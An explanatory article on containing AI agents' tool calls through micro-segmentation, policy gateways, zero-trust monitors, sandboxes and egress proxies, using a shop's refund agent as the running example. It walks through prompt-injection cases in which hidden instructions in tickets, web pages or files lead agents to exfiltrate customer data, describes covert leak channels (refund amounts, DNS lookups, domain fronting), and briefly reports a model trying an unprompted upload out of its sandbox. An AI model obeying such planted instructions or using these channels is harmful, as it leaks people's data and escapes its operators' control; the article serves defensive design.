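# Micro-segmentation and policy controls on the tool calls of AI agents

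## What an AI agent's tool call is and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database query, an email client, a payment system or a shell that runs code. A language model only produces text, so an agent affects the world only when some other program reads that text and acts on it. An operator can place checks between the text and the action to log a request, hold it for a person to review, or refuse it.

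The main controls on an agent's tool calls are micro-segmentation and policy rules. Micro-segmentation limits what the agent can reach by dividing a system into small zones, down to a single workload or process, with explicit rules on which zones may connect. Policy rules limit what the agent may ask of the services it can reach. Security engineers developed both ideas for employees, laptops and servers before AI agents existed, and they fit agents imperfectly.

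A shop might use an agent with four tools to handle refunds. `read_ticket` fetches a customer's message, `lookup_customer` returns a customer's record, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `send_email` sends a message. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent normally reads the ticket, looks up the order, issues the refund and emails a confirmation.

### From the model to the service

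Many agents find and call tools on separate servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. Its main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to a release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

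Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out the steps of a tool call. The agent program first asks the server for a list of its tools, which includes each tool's name, a plain-language description and the expected arguments. The model picks a tool from the list, and the agent program turns that choice into a tool call, a structured request that holds the tool's name and its arguments. For the kettle refund, the call holds `issue_refund`, an order number and an amount. The server executes the request and returns a result, which the model reads before it decides on the next step. The request also includes metadata about the protocol version and the calling program, but no required field records why the model requested the refund.

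An operator can intervene before any call is made, by leaving a tool off the list shown to the agent. MCP allows this list to depend on the authorization the caller presents. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes a similar setup at GitHub, where a list at the gateway determines which tools an agent can see, and write operations go through a separate job with its own permissions.

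Once the model has proposed a call, the agent program has the fullest record of it: the user's request, everything the model has read, the earlier calls with their results, and the new arguments. The agent program is also the natural place to ask a person for approval. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but an implementer can leave this out and still conform because the wording is "should".

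The call next reaches the tool gateway, if the operator has installed one. This is a service between agents and tools that can check, log or refuse calls. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes Amazon's version, in which a rule can refer to the user's role, the call's arguments and the time of day. In one AWS example, a clinician may reschedule appointments only for patients in their own panel. The shop could similarly allow the agent to refund only orders belonging to the customer whose ticket is open. This rule works only if the customer's identity reaches the gateway with the call. AWS lists failing to pass it on as a common mistake. Every call then runs with the agent's own permissions, and the services behind the gateway cannot apply limits for individual users.

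Less of a tool call is visible from the network. A firewall that does not decrypt traffic can record which machine contacted which address and how much data they exchanged, but it cannot read the request. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can, but until July 2026 it had to parse the whole body of an MCP request to find the tool's name, as a Model Context Protocol design proposal explains. The name now also appears in a header, and developers can have selected arguments copied into headers too. The proxy can read headers without parsing the body, but it must still decrypt the traffic because headers are encrypted too. The specification advises developers not to copy personal data into headers. That would normally rule out an email recipient's address, even though it is the argument a shop would most like to check. A tool server on the same machine as the agent may exchange messages with it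 without using the network.

At the far end of the call, the MCP server and the service behind it receive the full arguments and the caller's credentials, but they have less information about what came before. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records, so that any copy of a server can answer any request. A server that needs to connect one call with the next now issues an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The identifier doesn't prove that the caller may use it, so the server should check the caller's authorization each time. The maintainers removed sessions for reliability and scale, but the change also affects security, because only the agent program holds the history of what the agent has done unless the server or gateway builds its own log by caller.

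When a tool lets the agent run code, one call can start activity that none of these points records. In an attack described in *AgentLoupe* (2026), the attacker uses the agent to install a scheduled job, which later opens a shell and connects to the outside. The agent program's logs contain the original exchange and the installation, but not the later connection. Operating system monitors detect the connection but cannot trace it to the exchange that caused it. *Agent-Warden* (2026) makes the same point about generated scripts and child processes. The refund agent mostly avoids this problem because it has four fixed tools and no shell, but a coding agent faces it constantly.

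### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that leads the agent to follow someone else's instructions. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how developers build these systems. They join their own instructions and outside content into a single prompt, then treat the answer as though the model kept the two separate, which it does not. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything so far, so a sentence in a customer's message can steer that prediction just as a developer's can. David C's example is a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. He calls this indirect injection because the attacker has no access to the system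 and only writes something it will later process.

David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a web form passes an attacker's input to a database as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the database from ever treating input as a command. David C thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix, though he argues from how current models work and offers no measurements. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. If the model will always be open to such tricks, designers should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools, and put fixed limits outside the model.

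A rule written into the prompt, such as "never email records to strangers", does not enforce a limit on tool calls, because an attacker's text may override it. AWS draws the same conclusion and asks for a check before the tool runs, regardless of how the agent decided to call it.

David C also repeats a principle from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied literally to the shop, this would take `issue_refund` away from the agent as soon as it opened a ticket, because no shop lets customers issue their own refunds. The principle is sound as a warning, but an agent that does useful work for strangers will nearly always hold some power they lack, so the practical problem is to limit how that power can be used.

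### Zero trust and micro-segmentation

Computer networks used to check traffic at the edge and trust whatever was inside, so an attacker who got in could move about freely. Zero trust drops the assumption that anything inside is safe. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards institute NIST, compares the old arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. It recommends making that area as small as possible, putting the checkpoint close to what it protects, and deciding on each request separately.

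Rose and colleagues split the checkpoint into two roles. The policy decision point checks a request against the rules and decides whether to allow it. The policy enforcement point intercepts the request and carries out that decision. In the Amazon design above, the rules engine decides and the gateway enforces. Rose and colleagues also note that a checkpoint cannot apply policy beyond its own place in the flow of traffic. If a script written by the agent can open its own connection to the customer database, the gateway cannot apply its rules to that connection. They therefore require that resources be reachable only through an enforcement point.

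Micro-segmentation traditionally meant small ranges of IP addresses with fixed rules about who could connect. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a wider definition in *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025). There, the rules draw on contextual attributes of the connection, such as the user's identity and the state of the device, and the enforcement points can be in a host, an application, a database or an operating system as well as in a firewall. Under this definition, micro-segmentation includes both a gateway that allows or blocks tool calls based on role and arguments and a firewall rule around the container in which the agent runs.

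CISA describes an access decision in six steps, which apply easily to the refund. The agent requests `issue_refund`. The enforcement point holds the request and sends its details to the decision point. The decision point applies its rules, consults other sources if the rules require it (CISA names device health, threat intelligence and logs), records its decision and sends it back. The enforcement point then allows or refuses the call.

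Zero trust starts from default deny, which means the system refuses whatever the rules do not expressly permit. The operator does not have to anticipate every attack, but someone must list every legitimate action. Rose and colleagues expect an initial tuning period in which the system refuses requests it should have approved.

CISA illustrates the use of attributes with a user who connects from a known device during business hours, and then again at night from an unknown device abroad. Such attributes are good at exposing stolen credentials, but prompt injection doesn't change them. An agent that follows malicious instructions in a ticket is still the real agent, running on its usual machine with valid credentials during business hours. Detecting the attack therefore has to rely on the content of the agent's calls, or on how those calls relate to each other and to the task.

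### Four meanings of "suspicious"

People who write about blocking suspicious tool calls mean at least four different things by the word, and each takes different information to detect.

A call may be *forbidden by a rule*. If the shop caps refunds at 200 euros, a call to refund 900 euros breaks the cap. Checking the call against the rule is enough to detect this, so any enforcement point that can read the call's arguments can enforce the cap.

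A call may be *permitted but unrelated to the task*. For example, the refund agent may look up customers, but it should not look up a second customer while handling the first one's refund. To detect this, a checker needs a description of the task. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on a coding agent told to download and build a program. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then read a file of system accounts and sent it to a collection server. The researchers' tool recorded the agent's exchanges with its model and its actions in the operating system, reduced 521 events to 37, and passed these to a second language model, which flagged the actions as inconsistent with the stated goal. The test shows that the idea can work, but it covers a single attack that the researchers built themselves, and they give no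 false alarm rate (the share of harmless calls that a detector flags or blocks).

A call may be *unusual against past behaviour*. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and one day asks for more than 100. A system that checks each request separately approves them all, because the officer's role allows each one, but a system that keeps a history can raise an alert. The history measures only difference from habit, so an attacker who takes one extra record per ticket may never stand out, while the rise in returns the week after Christmas will look suspicious in any refund department.

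Finally, calls may be *harmless alone but harmful in sequence*. Looking up a customer and then sending an email can leak data, but an agent makes the same two calls each time it confirms a refund. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whose record went into the message and whose address it went to. That requires provenance, the record of which sources a piece of data or an instruction came from.

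### The ticket

Suppose one ticket contains, below the complaint about the kettle, instructions for the agent to collect customer records and email them to an outside address. The model follows the instructions, so the agent calls `lookup_customer` repeatedly and then calls `send_email` with the records in the body.

| Point on the path | Information available there | What could give the attack away |
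|---|---|---|
| Agent program | The ticket, the task, all calls so far | Instructions inside a customer's message; an email that has nothing to do with the refund |
| Tool gateway | Tool names, arguments, identities if passed on; earlier calls if it keeps them | The recipient; lookups of customers other than the one on the ticket |
| Network control | A connection from the agent to the shop's own tool servers | Very little, as these are its usual destinations |
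| Customer database | Each lookup and the credentials behind it | The number of lookups |
| Mail service | Recipient and full text | An unfamiliar recipient; a message full of records |

None of these signs is conclusive. Restricting recipients to the shop's own domain would block every confirmation, because the shop's customers all have outside addresses. The network control is weak here because of the tools in this example. The attacker's address is an argument in a request to a permitted service, and no machine in the agent's zone ever connects to it. If the agent had a shell and uploaded the records straight to a server abroad, the firewall would have an unfamiliar destination to check, while the gateway might have nothing to inspect.

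Several kinds of evidence bear on how well these controls work. Theory can show what no rule or alarm could achieve, under assumptions that a real deployment may not meet. A working system shows that a mechanism runs and how much delay it adds. Controlled experiments measure how often attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent still finishes, but only for the attacks the researchers thought to try. Field data and surveys are the best guide to how much staff time the controls take and what operators will tolerate. Incident reports describe actual harm, but only in cases that someone noticed and chose to publish.

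## What theory says a rule or an alarm can achieve

Between 1972 and 2000, computer scientists worked out several limits on what access rules and alarms can do. They had shared mainframes and office networks in mind, but their arguments apply to any program that acts with permissions someone gave it, including an AI agent making tool calls. Some of the results are proofs, while others are informal arguments from a handful of examples and deserve less confidence.

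### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on how to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The operating systems of the time had more than 100,000 instructions, and much of that code had unrestricted access to memory, so one mistake could give a hostile user control of the machine. That was too much code for anyone to check, so Anderson proposed moving the access decisions into one small component, the reference monitor. Whenever a user's program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may access.

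Anderson set three conditions for such a mechanism: it must always run, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test. A tool gateway fails the first condition if the agent has another route to the same service. It fails the second if the agent can edit the gateway's rules, which a coding agent with write access to its own settings may be able to do. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for AI agents, whose guarantee does not cover any policy that lets an agent change the monitor or its rules.

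A short program that compares an email's recipient with a list meets the size condition, because engineers can read and test it. A reviewer model, which is a second language model that judges a proposed call before it runs, doesn't meet Anderson's definition because engineers can't check it this way. It may still be worth having, but it is an alarm with an error rate.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The right-hand column applies each principle to the refund agent.

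| Principle | What it asks for | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection small and simple | A short set of gateway rules that one person can read |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse unless a rule permits | A new tool stays unavailable until someone adds it |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | The fiftieth lookup gets the same check as the first |
| Open design | Do not depend on a secret design | The rules still hold after an attacker has read them |
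| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible | A large refund needs the agent's request and a clerk's approval |
| Least privilege | Give each program only what its job needs | The agent has no tool for deleting customers |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | The agent carries no memory from one ticket to the next |
| Psychological acceptability | Make correct use easy | Clerks can understand an approval request at a glance |

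The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to permit a legitimate call, the agent fails at its work and a colleague soon complains, whereas everything appears to work if someone forgets to prohibit a harmful one. Complete mediation casts doubt on the "always allow" button in some agent programs, because the program then reuses an old decision after the circumstances may have changed. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of such stored decisions, though they presented all eight principles as warnings to a designer and not as absolute rules.

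The refund agent could satisfy every row of the table and still obey the instructions hidden in the ticket, because they use only tools that the agent also needs for legitimate refunds. Anderson stated that a reference monitor only keeps programs within their authorizations, and that someone has to define those authorizations separately.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' source code into runnable programs, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operators let the compiler write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing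 file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Every check in this story worked. Hardy explains that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular write. The company had granted it access to the directory for statistics, and the compiler used that access on a user's behalf.

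An agent with valid permissions is in the same position as the compiler. The shop authorizes it to look up any customer and email anyone, and the ticket influences how it uses that authority. When the agent looks up a second customer, the database receives genuine credentials and a well-formed request, neither of which shows whether the shop or the ticket's author wanted the lookup. The agent is also much easier to confuse than the compiler was. The Tymshare user controlled only one file name used by fixed code, while a ticket's author can influence which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what arguments.

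Hardy also explains why extra checks didn't help. The compiler could have refused all output to the protected directory, but some users had a legitimate reason to write there. It could have refused to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. Each new permission made a secure program insecure, and new restrictions broke legitimate programs. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for letting a program open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". An organization that tries to list the addresses its agent may write to would have the same problem.

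His solution was capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The Tymshare compiler would have received one capability for the statistics file and another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security software company Semgrep, recommends the same approach for AI agents.

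In the shop, opening a ticket could give the agent one handle for that customer's record and one for replying to that customer. The reply tool would have no recipient field, so the agent could not carry out an instruction to email an outside address. The lookup tool would have no name field, so an attacker who was also the customer could obtain only their own data. Unusual cases would be harder to serve. If a customer returns a gift, for example, the order is in someone else's record, and the agent has no handle for it.

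Capabilities also do not prevent every confused deputy attack. An agent that settles a claim for a damaged delivery might hold capabilities for the customer's record, the customer's inbox and the courier's inbox, and a hidden instruction could lead it to send the record to the courier. It has permission for each step but should not combine them. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from these attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which broadly means that untrusted input must not influence what a system protects. Enforcing that requirement takes provenance, a record of where data came from.

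### Rules that need a memory

Suppose the agent sends an email to Anna that reads "The delivery address is 12 Mill Lane." In one case, Anna asked which address the shop has for her, and the agent looked it up. In another, her ticket contained a hidden instruction, and 12 Mill Lane is a different customer's address. The two `send_email` calls are identical. A rule based only on the call must therefore either block both, including Anna's legitimate reply, or allow both and leak the other customer's address.

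A rule that checks each call on its own cannot express "no customer data leaves after the agent has read an untrusted ticket", because whether a call breaks that rule depends on what happened before it. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of an email that is safe if its text depends only on a public document, but unsafe if it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file.

A monitor can enforce such rules if it keeps a record. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example "no Send after FileRead". The monitor starts in a state where the program may do anything. When the program first reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, where it halts the program if it tries to send. Replacing the file read with `read_ticket` and the send with `send_email` turns this into a rule for the shop, which the monitor can enforce with one bit of memory.

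Unfortunately, the rule would stop every refund confirmation, because the agent always reads a ticket before it writes to anyone. A narrower rule would need information about where the message's contents came from, which several experimental systems try to track from one call to the next.

Schneider's main result concerns what any such monitor can enforce, however much it remembers. He considers mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would violate the policy. They have three limitations:

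- The monitor observes one run of the program, so it must judge that run without comparing it with other possible runs.
- It has no knowledge of the future. If the steps so far violate the policy, it cannot let them pass in the hope that a later step will put things right, because the program might stop first.
- It must recognise a violation after a finite number of steps.

A policy that fits within these limits is a safety property, which means that some specified bad thing never happens. In symbols, let Γ be the set of acceptable runs and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a run σ. Γ is a safety property if and only if, for every run σ:

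σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

In words, every unacceptable run reaches a point after which nothing can make it acceptable. Schneider proves that a watch-and-halt monitor cannot enforce any policy outside this class. Access control belongs to the class because a violation is a single unauthorized step. Basin (2012), summarizing the result, notes that access rules that depend on history also belong to it. The two-state rule above is one such rule.

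No finite run can show that the promise "every valid refund eventually reaches the customer" has been broken, because the agent could still pay later, so the promise is not a safety property. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can prevent a seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but cannot make the seller deliver. A gateway that refuses every call would satisfy every safety property in the shop's rulebook, so figures for blocked attacks mean little without figures for task completion.

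The theorem also holds in one direction only, because there are safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. "No customer waits more than two days" is a safety property, but the gateway cannot stop time from passing. A monitor can enforce a property only if it can prevent the step that violates it, and a log analyser that reads about an email an hour after it was sent cannot do that.

Such a monitor also cannot prevent leaks exactly. Suppose the shop's database marks some customers as suspected fraudsters, and the agent emails Anna "We cannot process this refund automatically." Whether the message reveals something about the mark depends on what the agent would have written without the mark. If it would have written the same message, Anna has learned nothing about the mark. The monitor cannot check this because it sees only the run that actually happened.

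A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as "no email contains text derived from a fraud mark". This rule prevents the leak if the monitor tracks derivation correctly, but it may also block messages that would have revealed nothing. Some of the legitimate work lost to data-tracking rules is therefore inherent in the problem, so better engineering can reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

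The proof covers monitors that can only watch a program and halt it. Monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. The proof also does not cover mechanisms that analyse the program before it runs, because they have information about runs that have not happened. Such analysis is much easier for ordinary code than for a language model that chooses its steps as it goes.

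### Confinement

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem. In the shop's case, the program is the agent, and the data would go to whoever wrote the hidden instructions.

Lampson lists ways a program can leak data. Some are obvious, such as memory that lasts from one use to the next, files the program's owner can read later, and messages. Less obviously, a program can encode data in the bill for its services, since the owner has to receive a copy. It can also alternate between heavy and light computation while a second program measures how much the machine slows down and decodes the pattern. Lampson calls a route like the bill a legitimate channel, and one like the machine's speed, which nobody intended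 for communication, a covert channel.

The refund amount can leak information, like the bill in Lampson's example. If the agent may choose any amount up to 200 euros, to the cent, it has about 20,000 options, so each refund can carry roughly 14 bits of information to the customer. A sixteen-digit number takes about 53 bits, so four refunds would be enough to send one. An attacker with access to `send_email` would have little reason to use refunds. But if the shop restricted email and left the refund amount free, it would reduce the leak without stopping it.

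The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson rejects it as impractical, and an agent without tools would be useless. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposes masking, in which the caller determines everything that enters the channel. The shop could calculate the refund from the order and send a fixed confirmation text, so that the model chooses neither the amount nor the wording. The model would still choose whether and when to issue the refund, and those choices carry a little information. Lampson accepts that complete enforcement may demand too much, and suggests limiting how much can leak as a less demanding option.

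Lampson's argument is much less formal than Schneider's. He says there is unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel through which data can leak from a system of even moderate complexity, and he offers his list as the range of cases he could think of. Such a list is harder to complete for an agent because operators keep adding tools, and each tool may bring a new channel. For example, a tool that fetches web pages can leak customer data in the address it requests.

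### Why counting blocked connections misleads

Lampson adds that if a confined program calls one that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. Otherwise the first can pass it the data, and the second can leak it. For network segments, this means that what an agent can reach depends on paths through several services as well as on its own connections.

Removing most of the links between services may not reduce the number of services an agent can reach. Suppose the agent is one of ten services, each of which may open a connection to any of the other nine, for a total of 90 directed links. The security team then writes rules that remove 87% of the links, leaving 12. The agent can still reach the services it may connect to directly, the services those may connect to, and so on. If nine of the 12 remaining links form a chain that starts at the agent and runs through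 all the other services, the agent can still reach all nine.

Nine links are enough for such a chain, so the team could remove the other 81 of the 90 links, or 90%, and the agent could still reach every service. If the team instead removed only the nine links that lead out of the agent, or 10% of the total, the agent could reach nothing. The percentage of links removed therefore gives almost no information about what a compromised agent can reach. It is more useful to count the services the agent can reach, especially those that hold sensitive data or can send it out.

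Reachability describes the worst case for how far an attacker could get. A link allows one service to open a connection to another, but to move along the chain, an attacker must take over each service or get it to pass on a harmful request. The attacker may well be stopped somewhere along a chain of nine. The calculation also ignores the data returned in replies, so a database that isn't allowed to open any connections can still return its records to anyone allowed to query it.

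Even a very short list of reachable services would not stop the attack in the ticket, because the attack uses only links that the shop needs for its confirmations.

### How rare attacks swamp an alarm

An operator who cannot write a rule for every bad call may use a detector that flags suspicious ones. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed that the usefulness of such an alarm depends mostly on how rarely it goes off for harmless events. His first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people than sick ones that false positives far outnumber true ones.

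The same calculation works for tool calls. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are real:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) / [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(harmless) × P(alert | harmless)]

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector that catches 95% of hostile calls and has a false alarm rate of 1% would raise about 9.5 true alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones (1% of 99,990). Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, a day's alerts would take about 84 hours of staff time.

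For half the alerts to be real, the false ones must also come to 9.5 a day, which is a false alarm rate of 9.5 / 99,990, or about 1 in 10,500. A better detection rate hardly changes this, since even a detector that caught every hostile call would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000.

| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
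| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

Axelsson's example was a small office network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms were real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, about 58% were. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms were real, even with perfect detection.

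The arithmetic is certain given its inputs, but how many false alarms people will tolerate is an empirical question. Axelsson set the limit at 50% and thought even that was generous. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people would have lost faith in the alarm by then. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies for how long to wait before acting. Waiting works against an intruder who gives himself away gradually, but a single email can leak all the customer records at once.

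Blocking flagged calls automatically saves staff time, but false alarms then disrupt service to customers. If every refund takes four calls and false alarms occur at random, a false alarm rate of 1% per call interrupts nearly 4% of legitimate refunds.

The operator can partly control the base rate. Suppose fixed rules clear 95,000 of the daily calls as harmless, and the remaining 5,000 include all ten hostile ones. The same detector now raises about 50 false alerts and 9.5 true ones, so roughly one alert in six is real. This is a good reason to combine rules with detectors, provided the rules don't clear any hostile calls by mistake.

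Overall accuracy, which product descriptions often quote, is almost worthless here because a detector that never raises an alert classifies 99.99% of these calls correctly. The formula also assumes a fixed detection rate, but attackers can rewrite their instructions until they get past the detector. Measured error rates therefore need to be read together with the attacks used to measure them.

### Wrong rules and shared weaknesses

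None of these results can show that a rule expresses what its author wanted. Schneider points out that "no Send after FileRead" works only if the definition of Send includes every way of sending, and some of them may be hard to find. At the shop, a refund might include a reference text that appears on the customer's bank statement, and a rule about `send_email` would not cover it. Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the policy matches what the user intended, and their guarantee doesn't cover harm that the policy itself permits.

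A rule can also be complete but rely on a bad input. Suppose the gateway allows lookups only for the customer named in the ticket. If an attacker puts a victim's name in the ticket, the lookup satisfies the rule and the monitor correctly approves it. The rule should have used the customer who logged in. No analysis of the monitor would reveal this mistake, because it is in which fact the rule checks.

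The other open question is how much protection several layers give together. Schneider proves that combined monitors enforce all their policies, so a call runs only if every monitor allows it. That result assumes that each monitor works correctly and that the program cannot interfere with it. Axelsson listed as an unanswered question whether a combination of imperfect layers is even as secure as each measure alone. An added gateway can reduce security, for instance, if it stores the credentials for every tool and an attacker breaks into it.

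Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both. If both miss the same attacks, the second detector adds nothing and 5% still get through. If each detector also raises false alarms on 1% of harmless calls, the two together can raise them on up to 2%.

The assumption that two layers fail independently is hard to defend when both are language models that read the same ticket, because wording that misleads the agent may also mislead its reviewer. A rule that compares the recipient with the customer's record doesn't depend on the wording, so it is more likely to fail on different attacks from the agent. Only tests of both layers against the same attacks can measure how much their failures overlap.

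## How network segments around agents are built, and what tests of them show

A network rule allows or blocks a connection based on facts such as which program is connecting and to what address. The rule doesn't use the text the model reads, such as a ticket, so wording that misleads the model has no effect on the rule. Operators usually nest several boundaries around an agent, from the process that runs its code out to the private links to its tools, and different facts are available at each boundary.

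### From the process outwards

The innermost boundary is around a process. A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network, but the program still shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with everything else on the machine. The kernel limits the program to what its container holds, so the program can't read a folder that isn't mounted there or use a network interface the container lacks. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide to running the company's coding agent, includes a container with no outside network. Direct connections and name lookups fail inside it, and the only way out is a socket file that leads to a proxy on the host.

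A flaw in the shared kernel could let code escape from the container. gVisor, an extra layer of software, reduces that risk by handling most of the requests a program would otherwise send to the kernel. According to Anthropic, pure computation runs at about normal speed under gVisor, but programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

Testers check a container by trying a forbidden action from inside it, such as creating a file in the user's home directory or connecting to an outside host. If the action is blocked, the restriction is on, but this doesn't show that the kernel would resist a skilled escape attempt.

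InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* recounts a case from October 2026 in which a network boundary held. The AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba, on a task about writing detection rules. Unprompted, the model tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. Nobody had anticipated this, but the upload failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet. Cohere sells competing models, but it published the trace. Cohere put the rate of such attempts at less than one call in 100,000, which is too rare for a few hundred test runs to reveal.

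A virtual machine adds a separate kernel. Code that takes over this kernel must still break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. The hypervisor gives the virtual machine access only to the devices and folders the operator has attached. Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, the machine has no external network interface and sends all its traffic over a virtual socket to a proxy on the host. As with a container, testers try to reach the host's files and network from inside the virtual machine.

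Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Anthropic's own account, *How we contain Claude across products*, reports that the hypervisors and system-call filters in its products have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy the company wrote itself. Because Cowork runs in a virtual machine, monitoring software showed customers' security teams only one opaque process on the employee's computer. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

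Rules between workloads control which services inside the operator's network may connect, typically by source, destination and port. AWS recommends separate public, internal and privileged zones with only the required paths between them. Such rules can keep the refund agent away from the payroll database. To test them, the operator tries to reach every neighbouring service from the agent's own position and compares the results with the list of permitted connections. This test covers only direct connections. GitLab, which runs a software development platform, points out that an agent that takes over a permitted service also gains that service's connections, as in the chain described earlier.

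### The egress proxy and its allowlist

An egress proxy controls connections to the outside. The agent's program sends the proxy a host's name, and the proxy checks it against the egress allowlist, the list of permitted outside destinations. If the name is on the list, the proxy opens the connection. For encrypted traffic, the program then sets up a tunnel through the proxy, so the proxy can read the host's name but not the path, method or contents of the request.

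A program can exploit this with domain fronting, in which it gives the proxy the name of a permitted host, then names a different host inside the encrypted request. If one provider hosts both, it may deliver the request to the second host. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can detect the mismatch, but the operator must install the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment so that programs accept it. Decryption also allows finer rules. Microsoft's *Control egress*, a guide to its Azure sandboxes, describes rules that can refer to the path and the HTTP method, so an operator could allow an agent to read from a site without letting it post there.

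Allowing only the exact host an agent needs may still permit too much. Docker warns that allowing `github.com` gives access to everything users publish there, and that an agent could use it to send data out. Anthropic learned of the same problem from an attack that someone outside the company reported. Claude Cowork had permission to contact `api.anthropic.com` because it needs Anthropic's service to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to a permitted host.

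Anthropic had treated the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as granting access to every function at that domain. Its fix was a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine. Anthropic's servers could not have made this check, because requests from Claude Cowork look the same as those from any other customer.

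### Name resolution and private links

Many firewalls filter traffic by numeric address and have no access to the host's name. To enforce a rule that identifies a host by name, the network software reads the answers to name lookups and permits the addresses they contain. rig-research's *Default-deny egress on GKE Dataplane V2* (2026), a set of engineering notes, lists the limits of this method in Google's service for running containers. A rule supports at most 50 addresses per lookup, and the wildcard `*.company.com` matches `eu.company.com` but not `eu.api.company.com`. If several sites share an address, a rule that permits one may also permit the others.

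A DNS lookup can itself carry data. If a program looks up `card-4111.attacker.example`, the resolver may forward the query to the attacker's name server, and the attacker can read the digits in the name even though the agent never connects to that server. The strictest mode of Microsoft's Azure sandboxes blocks all traffic except web requests and lookups through Azure's own name service, so whether data can leave this way depends on which names that service forwards. An operator can test this by looking up a name in a domain they own and checking whether the query reaches their name server.

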